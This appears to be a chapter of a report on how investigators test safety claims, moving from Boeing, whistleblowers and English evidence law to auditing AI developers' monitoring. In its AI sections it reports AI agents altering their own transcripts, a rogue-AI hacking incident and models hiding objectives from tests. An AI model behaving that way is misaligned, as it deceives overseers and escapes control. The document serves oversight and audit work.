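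An investigator who chooses whom to interview avoids the main weakness of volunteered testimony. A review of the aircraft maker Boeing, published in February 2024, took this approach. Congress ordered the review in a 2020 law, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, convened a panel of 24 experts, who reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews, and met employees at six Boeing sites.

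The panel that reviewed Boeing's safety culture made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It did not find objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's descriptions, and it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Interviewers can find a gap like this only if they speak to people at several levels of a company. If most of the volunteers are unhappy junior staff, they could describe their own experience accurately, but an investigator might still be unable to tell what managers believed.

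The panel also looked at Boeing employees who check aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to make it harder for supervisors to interfere with their work. The panel concluded that this had helped, but that supervisors could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. Employees who expect to be punished for reporting a problem may also keep it from a visiting expert who interviews them.

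As with the Senate's interviews of Amazon workers, how interviewers choose people matters more than how many they interview. If managers suggest the names, even 2,500 interviews could lead to the wrong conclusion. An expert panel is also better at describing how a company works than at proving a particular statement false, and this panel had no mandate to investigate individual accidents.

### Whistleblowers

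Employees expose a substantial share of corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17% of them to light, more than auditors (10%) or the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%).

Financial rewards seemed to make employees more likely to expose fraud. In health care, where whistleblowers who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties.

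Dyck and colleagues show that employees are important for detecting fraud, but they don't measure how often whistleblowers are right. Their sample consists of cases serious enough to become public, and they screened out suits that looked frivolous. It omits mistaken complaints that never became public cases and frauds that employees knew about but never reported. The study is also about financial fraud, and a false safety claim may not leave the trail of payments that a false account usually does.

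Complaints that stay inside a company are far more common. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analyzes nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 US companies made through internal hotlines and websites. Companies whose employees used these systems more, by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ), had 6.9% fewer material lawsuits over the next three years and settlements that were 20.4% lower in total.

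The study is strong evidence against treating a low number of complaints as a sign of safety. It does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since well-run companies may both encourage complaints and get into less trouble. If a company cites a low number of hotline complaints to support a safety claim, an investigator should find out whether employees know about the hotline and trust it, and what happened to the last few people who used it.

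### Memory and documents in the English courts

English judges have argued for more than a decade about how far to trust documents over memory. The most influential judgment came in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), an investment dispute. Mr Justice Leggatt wrote that people rewrite their memories each time they recall them, and that neither a vivid memory nor a confident witness is a reliable sign of accuracy. He thought litigation made this worse. A lawyer drafts the witness's statement, the witness reads documents and rereads the drafts, and by the trial the witness may be remembering this material rather than the events.

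He concluded that a judge in a commercial case should place "little if any reliance at all" on recollections of conversations, and should work from documents and known facts instead. He still thought oral evidence was useful, mainly because lawyers can question a witness about the documents. *The importance of contemporary documents*, a guide by the barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row, quotes the passage in full along with later rulings. In one of these, *Simetra v Ikon* (2019), Lord Justice Males singled out internal emails and instant messages as the documents where "a witness's guard is down".

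Later that year the Court of Appeal set limits on Leggatt's approach in *Martin v Kogan* (2019), usually called *Kogan v Martin*. The case was about who wrote the screenplay for a film on the singer Florence Foster Jenkins. Nicholas Martin and Julia Kogan had lived together for much of the time it was being written. The trial judge took *Gestmin* as a warning against relying on recollection at all, and decided important points from the documents alone.

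The appeal judges called this a serious error and ordered a new trial. They held that *Gestmin* addressed commercial cases and lays down no general principle. They also held that a judge who disbelieves sworn evidence must explain why. The barrister Andy Lane quotes their reasoning that two people living together were unlikely to have written down all the ideas Kogan said they had bounced off each other at speed. At the retrial in 2021, the High Court recognised Kogan as a joint author with a 20% share.

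Leggatt's approach still has defenders. Beeton (2019), in *Memory and the documentary record in cases involving disputes of fact*, discusses a medical negligence case in which a mother said that she had chosen a caesarean section. A doctor's note from 12 days before the birth recorded that she was "keen" to have labour induced. The judge warned against treating *Gestmin* as a formula, partly because the note's accuracy was itself in dispute. He still rejected the mother's account, since it had changed over time and no record mentioned her choice. Beeton argues that the judge was relying on much the same view of memory as Leggatt, and that judges should state such assumptions openly so that the parties can challenge them. That is a good argument for explaining how memory fails, but it does not excuse a judge who stops there, as the first judge in *Kogan* did.

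An appeal judge has since questioned the accuracy of documents, the other half of the comparison. In *Judging Truth from Memory*, a lecture to commercial barristers, Popplewell (2023) pointed out that a person who writes a note the same day has already interpreted what happened. Someone who goes into a meeting hoping for agreement may hear an ambiguous answer as a yes, and the note will contain the same mistake. The wording of a question can also distort an early account. In a 1974 experiment, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated how fast the cars were going. Of those asked about the speed when the cars "smashed into" each other, 32% later said they had seen broken glass, although there was none in the film.

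A note written soon after an event can be inaccurate. In the High Court case *Jaffé -v- Greybull Capital and others* (2024), two witnesses disagreed about what one of them had said at a meeting eight years earlier. Hill Dickinson's *Encoding of memories, witness and documentary evidence* reports that the judge considered both honest, although one had written a note within a day of the meeting that supported their account. The judge tested the note against the other evidence and found it inaccurate, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

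Popplewell also challenged the idea that memory keeps fading. In a study of what Americans remembered about the attacks of September 11, 2001, most of the forgetting happened in the first year, with little more over the next nine. If memories of work fade similarly, Richard Roll's account of Fujitsu may have been little worse after fifteen years than after two, but OSHA's auditors arrived after most of the forgetting had happened. The comparison is rough, because few working days are as memorable as September 11, and retelling a story many times can change it.

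For safety claims, the most useful idea in *Kogan* is that some events leave records and others do not. A safety board's approval of a product should leave minutes and a date. A foreman who tells a miner to hang a dust pump in clean air is unlikely to put it in writing, so the absence of a memo is weak evidence that it never happened. Under a 2011 judgment by Lady Justice Arden, quoted by 33 Bedford Row, a judge may count a missing document against the side that called a witness if the document would probably have existed had the witness's account been true and that side is responsible for not producing it.

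The same guide suggests asking whether a document's writer knew it would become important, and whether they had a reason to protect themselves. Most of the Fujitsu engineers' working notes pass this test, but their decisions to blame users are more doubtful, because blaming users left Fujitsu with nothing to fix.

### How much a second source adds

Corroboration is valuable only if the second source could have contradicted the first. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Start with the odds that a safety claim is false, and update them for each new piece of evidence:

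new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is true)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a company's safety claim is false, then finds an internal document that is eight times as likely to exist if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds that the claim is false rise to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. An employee who has never seen the document then describes the same problem. If such an account is three times as likely when the claim is false, the odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96%.

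Now suppose the employee knows about the problem only from reading the document. They would give the same account whether or not the document was right, so the second factor is one and the odds stay at 8 to 1. Ten more employees who had only read it would add nothing either. Popplewell gives a similar warning about trials, where one mistaken document can shape the honest memories of five witnesses. Most real cases fall in between, as with the OpenAI witnesses who had first-hand experience of Sam Altman but had also compared notes.

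The exposure studies suggest a factor of roughly 1.3 for workers' reports that they were exposed. In a Dutch study in the review by Teschke and colleagues, 85% of workers whose urine showed solvent exposure said they were exposed, but so did 66% of workers whose urine did not, and 85 divided by 66 is about 1.3. The figures for chromium in the same study, and for wet work in the 2021 review, give about the same factor. Starting from even odds, one worker's report of exposure would raise the probability only to about 56%. It would take eight independent reports to match the document in the example. Colleagues talk to each other and compare themselves with the same workmates, so eight reports from one site would usually be worth less.

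Investigators rarely have measured values for factors like these, and two careful people could disagree about whether a document deserves an eight or a three. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began by thinking the claim was nine times likelier to be true than false would, after the same document and independent witness, put the odds that it was false at 24 to 9, or 73%. The calculation is most useful for finding double counting and for making people explain why they think a piece of evidence is strong.

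### Selection and hindsight in document searches

A factor of eight is reasonable for a document that an investigator asked for in advance or picked at random, but it may be far too high for the worst sentence in a large archive. Suppose a company's safety claim is true, but one in 10,000 of its messages still contains a line that looks damning out of context because somebody was joking, exaggerating or mistaken. A search of 50,000 messages would turn up about five such lines, with an over 99% chance of finding at least one. That chance could hardly be higher if the claim were false, so finding one such line is almost no evidence against the claim.

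The strength of internal messages as evidence depends on how many there are, who wrote them, and what happened next. Chance could not explain the decades of matching memos in the tobacco case. Defendants, like plaintiffs, can search selectively. A company with 50,000 messages will also have some in which staff praise its safety record, and it can show those to a jury.

Search terms also affect which documents an investigator sees. A search for "danger" or "unsafe" misses messages from staff who used a project's code name or a milder word, and it returns many routine safety notices. OpenAI's first searches for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed most of the relevant activity. An investigator can check a search by reading a random sample of the documents it did not return.

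Once people know that a disaster happened, the earlier warnings that a search finds look clearer than they did at the time. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three quarters of those who did not know what would happen thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who were given similar evidence and told that a flood had occurred judged the city negligent for not taking it.

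Witnesses are vulnerable to the same effect. Leggatt observed in *Gestmin* that people revise their memories of past beliefs to fit their present ones. An engineer may sincerely remember worrying about a warning they dismissed, or being reassured about one that worried them. A message written at the time is usually better evidence of a person's state of mind than their later memory.

Investigators can limit hindsight bias by reading the file in date order and writing down what a reasonable manager would have concluded at each point before reading the next document. They should also look at warnings that turned out to be harmless. If staff received 200 similar alerts in a year and 199 were harmless, ignoring the last one may have been an understandable mistake. If they received only three and all were serious, ignoring the last one is much harder to excuse.

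## How to test an AI developer's safety claim

AI developers make four main kinds of safety claim. They report test results, publish frameworks that promise precautions, state that safeguards such as monitoring are in place, and say how many incidents they have had. To check a claim, an outsider has to know which records would exist if it were true, who in the company would know, and how to get access to both.

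### The records behind each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Invented example | Records that would confirm or refute it | Staff who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | "The model cannot plan a cyberattack" | Every test run, including discarded ones; the model version and settings | Engineers who ran the tests |
| Promise in a safety framework | "We finish all safety tests before release" | Dated approvals, release checklists, requests for exceptions | Members of the safety board; the release manager |
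| Safeguard in place | "Every internal agent run is monitored" | Monitoring logs, changes to settings, alerts and the replies to them | Staff on duty for alerts; engineers who start the runs |
| Incident count | "We had three serious incidents this year" | The full incident list, the definition of "serious", the number of runs | Security staff; outside organisations that the incidents affected |

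A test result often covers less than readers assume. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a careful conclusion: in three weeks of testing through the interface that outside programmers use, an auditor found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A company that shortens this to "the model cannot assist with cyberattacks" drops the time limit, the type of access and the word "reliably". An investigator should also check that the company released the version it tested and reported any unfavourable runs.

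A promise in a company's safety framework can be tested once its deadline passes. If the company promised to finish its tests before release, comparing the date the tests ended with the release date shows whether it did. Requests for exceptions matter as much as approvals, because a company can follow its written procedure every time and still exempt its riskiest model.

Incident counts depend on definitions and on how staff label events. Fujitsu's engineers closed a real Horizon fault as user error, and an AI developer's staff could close a real escape as a harmless glitch. An investigator should therefore read a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed.

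### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

Some claims are about what a model would do when nobody is testing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot verify that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during the test gives the same answers as a model that never had one.

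Behavioural tests can show that a model is able to do something, such as write a working cyberattack, if it does so during the test. They can also measure bias, or how often a model fails under specified conditions. They are inadequate for verifying claims that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden goal.

A clean test result can be evidence, though Seth and Sankarapu are right that it is not proof. Suppose a set of tests exposes six in ten of the models that have a hidden objective. If a model had a 50% chance of having one before testing, a clean result would lower that probability to about 29%. If models with hidden objectives recognise every test and behave well, the probability stays at 50%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and it probably falls as models get better at recognising tests.

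Researchers can estimate the detection rate by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking people who haven't been told the objective to find it. In one exercise, teams with tools for examining the model's internal workings did much better than a team without access to its data. But a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Seth and Sankarapu want governments and developers to extend voluntary testing agreements to cover evidence from inside the model. One method is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe checking a million answers would flag nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also about 10,000 honest ones. Outside investigators rarely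 have the access needed to run probes, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet enough on their own.

For now, a claim that a model has no hidden goals should usually be graded "unproven". Claims about safeguards are more promising to investigate because a working safeguard leaves records.

### Who can obtain the records

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must publish safety frameworks, update them yearly, and post a report on each new model before releasing it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk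 from using models internally.

The law, usually called SB 53, also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

These duties produce little that the public can check. The state does not have to release incident reports or internal risk assessments in response to public records requests, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports, as Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* explains.

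The threshold for reporting is also high. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law that August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. California sued the company in November for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both are much older areas of law than SB 53.

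Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about how well it lets the state verify companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which companies design their own precautions and government bodies verify what they say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in 2026 fit the critics' description better. The state learned about the Hugging Face attack from public disclosures and had to use a general investigative subpoena to request more information.

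California has since begun to regulate auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that the governor signed on September 9, 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register, and the state will give credentials to independent verification organisations that apply. An executive order on September 18 brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing these organisations inside leading AI companies. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

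Illinois requires outside safety audits under a 2026 law that KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the country. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. The version agreed with the governor gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but the act was not due to take effect until January 1, 2027.

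The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a power of inspection. Articles 91 and 92 allow the European Commission to demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026. The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market, so it is less certain to apply to a model that a US developer uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

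One proposal before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their most capable systems. An emergency order under the act would also help investigators by requiring the company to preserve the model and its activity data for forensic review, according to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*.

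### Protection for staff who report

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law has two tiers of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk here means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

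This division is awkward for a product engineer who notices that a safeguard is off. To know whether SB 53 protects a report, the engineer must work out whether the lapse breaks the law, which may depend on the exact wording of the company's framework. Contractors are in a worse position because late amendments left them out, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

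An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and legal fees. Officers and directors must also receive quarterly summaries of employees' internal reports and the company's responses, except for reports that accuse them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). These summaries could become valuable evidence because they are written at the time and have named recipients. If a director later denies knowing of a problem, an investigator can check whether it appeared in a summary the director received.

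New York's general labor law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial danger to public safety. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also covers contractors and former staff.

Whistleblowers can also approach investigators directly. When California sued OpenAI, the attorney general's office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported.

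### The four AI Assurance Levels

Where the law doesn't give investigators access, they depend on agreements with the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit can establish.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model, with safety filters on or off; some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Already |
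| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related messages; any relevant employee | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
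| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Very little, except that nobody has a completely unknown way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed in their dates for levels 3 and 4 that significant investment would begin soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

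The most important difference between levels 2 and 3 is the ability to detect fraud. A level 2 auditor can discover that staff skipped a required test or that the company published only its best results, but assumes that nobody is falsifying the samples. That assumption would have been unsafe in the coal mines, where some contractors faked dust samples. A level 3 audit should detect most such concealment.

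METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI does not fit a single level. The researchers saw internal transcripts and interviewed staff, as at level 2, but they spent only six days on site and could not examine the safeguards. Publishing the terms of access is therefore more informative than assigning a level.

Some of the proposal's supporters would benefit from a growing market for audits. Brundage works at an institute that promotes AI auditing, and the other contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and an AI insurance company. This is a reason to be careful with their view of how much auditing the industry needs, but asking what an auditor took on trust is still useful.

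### Disclosing internal use of AI

Much of the risk now comes from models that companies use internally, often before any release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for developers to answer about models that do sensitive work, such as writing training code or testing other models. The questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They include:

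- how long agents usually work without human direction
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- what share of the company's internal AI computing goes to these models
- how the company has stress-tested its safeguards
- roughly how many employees have access to the models

The proposal would give regulators something specific to check. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risk, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for companies to describe how they have used a model, but neither sets out the details.

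The question about safeguards covers which ones a company has, such as monitoring or human approval, but it should also cover what share of internal runs each one applies to. A company that monitored only half of its outputs could truthfully answer "we monitor outputs." It would be better to ask how many runs took place in the past quarter and how many of those the monitoring software checked.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that detailed answers could reveal business plans or push competitors to automate their own research faster. They suggest publishing summaries, delaying some facts, and giving the rest to regulators or auditors in confidence. Their answer to companies that fear embarrassment is incomplete. They argue that finding a dangerous practice early is better than having an accident, which may not persuade a company that would rather not look. Developers could also respond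 by recording less, much as critics of the verdicts against Meta fear that companies will do less research.

### A worked example: "every internal agent run is monitored"

Suppose that a company publicly claims to monitor every internal agent run. All the figures about the company in this example are invented.

The investigator should define the claim's terms in writing before seeing any data. For example, a run could begin when someone gives an agent a task and end when the agent stops. If the agent starts ten helpers, that counts as eleven runs, because any of them could do harm. Tests and training count too, since the claim is about every run. This matters because OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

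"Monitored" could mean that the company stored a transcript, that software scanned it, or that a person would have responded to an alert. Here the two sides agree that software must check the complete transcript within an hour and send any alert to a named person on duty. If the company insists that storing a transcript counts as monitoring, its claim may be accurate in that sense but would mislead most readers.

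The investigator needs a list of runs that the company keeps for a purpose other than monitoring, such as the records behind its computing bills. The monitoring system's own list can't be used to find runs the system missed, because those runs won't be on it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more demanding version of this check for agreements between countries. Inspectors would verify each declared use of computing power and look for undeclared uses, for example by comparing the declared total with power readings from the data centre. A company's bills are less secure than a sealed power meter, but they are available now, and its finance staff have their own reasons to keep them accurate.

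In this example the computing records list 100,000 agent runs in a month, which used 200,000 hours of chip time. The bills cover 1,000,000 hours, and the company has documented 780,000 hours of other work:

1,000,000 − 780,000 − 200,000 = 20,000 unexplained hours

If runs average two hours, 20,000 hours is enough for another 10,000 runs. The company may have an innocent explanation, such as idle machines, but it should have to show it. Even a perfect match would not prove the list was complete, since staff may have recorded some agent runs as other work.

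**Random sampling.** A computer can check all 100,000 listed runs against the monitoring log and find any without an entry. But an entry does not prove that the software received the whole transcript or that an alert would have reached anyone. Checking both by hand might take half an hour per run, so the investigator picks 300 runs at random, which would take one person about four weeks to check. The company should hand over a fixed copy of the logs before it learns which runs are in the sample.

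Suppose that all 300 were properly monitored. If *p* is the share of all listed runs that were not, then:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If 1% of runs were unmonitored, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them, and a higher percentage would make that chance even smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper limit when a sample of this size contains no unmonitored runs. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. Out of 100,000 runs, about 1,000 could still be unmonitored. Checking 3,000 runs and finding none unmonitored would reduce that to about 100, but would take ten times as long.

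A sample of this size cannot prove that every run was monitored, but a single unmonitored run among the 300 would disprove it. The estimate for the full list would then be about 330 unmonitored runs, with an upper limit of roughly 1,600.

Gaps may also be concentrated in one place, such as a team whose new software the monitoring does not yet cover. If that team accounted for 500 of the 100,000 runs, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 22% of the time. The investigator should therefore sample some extra runs from every team and type of work. Because agents at OpenAI altered some of their own transcripts, it is also worth comparing part of the sample with records that agents could not edit.

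The 1% limit applies only to runs on the list. If the 20,000 unexplained hours came from 10,000 unmonitored runs, up to 11,000 of 110,000 runs, or 10%, could be unmonitored even though the sample was perfect.

**Separate interviews with engineers.** Interviews can uncover runs that are missing from the list. The investigator should choose engineers at random from the staff directory, add people who respond to alerts, and interview each person separately, without a manager present. Questions should be about events ("When did you last start an agent without monitoring?") rather than percentages, which people estimate badly. If one engineer in twenty knows of an unlisted system, 30 random interviews have about a 79% chance of including at least one who knows, though that person must also be willing to talk. Baker and colleagues similarly say that interviews and whistleblower programmes are simple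 to set up but depend on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

**The company should have a chance to explain.** Suppose the sample instead contains two unmonitored runs from the same afternoon, and the company blames a 40-minute outage. If there was an outage, an engineer should have written a note about it that day, and other runs in the same 40 minutes should have the same gap in monitoring. If the note and the other gaps exist, and the person who made the claim had not heard about the outage, the claim was probably an honest mistake. It was a lie if managers had exempted a whole category of runs months earlier and the person making the claim knew.

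**State the result.** If the sample is clean and the company can account for the unexplained hours, the investigator can report with 95% confidence that the company monitored at least about 99% of the listed runs that month. This is good evidence of a working safeguard, but it falls short of the company's claim. The result also goes out of date, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's findings should expire automatically when the conditions behind them change, for example when the company replaces its monitoring software.

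The result also doesn't show that the monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent. That requires a different test. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new ones.

### Confidentiality, cost and paid auditors

Developers have good reasons to keep some records private. Transcripts can contain trade secrets, and a detailed description of a safeguard could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Directors, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary.

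In the worked example, the investigator could publish the definitions, the sample size, the number of gaps and the unexplained hours without revealing any transcripts. Before anyone knows those figures, the agreement should commit both sides to publishing them. Otherwise the company could call a number confidential only when it is unfavourable.

Cost is a weaker objection to auditing the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues describe their estimates as very uncertain, but even several million dollars a year is little for these companies. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI-related venture capital in California reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies may find it harder to spare engineers' time to answer the auditors' questions. A $1 million audit could seriously burden a smaller developer, which is a reason to start with one important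 claim instead of the whole company.

Companies also have little incentive to pay for an audit. A level 2 audit costs about as much as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, and a company that skips the audit may never face that penalty. Under a new California law, however, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm.

The hardest problem is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from taking work if a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity, and from reviewing their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. Brundage and colleagues would add public disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for the most lenient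 auditor. At level 3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

An auditor may still feel pressure to please the company that chooses it, even if the company pays no fee. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but the wish to keep good relations with AI companies still influenced some of its drafting. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a charge on all large developers. Auditors would then depend on the regulator for their next job, and the regulator might have its own reasons to prefer a reassuring report, so someone should also recheck a sample of the audits.
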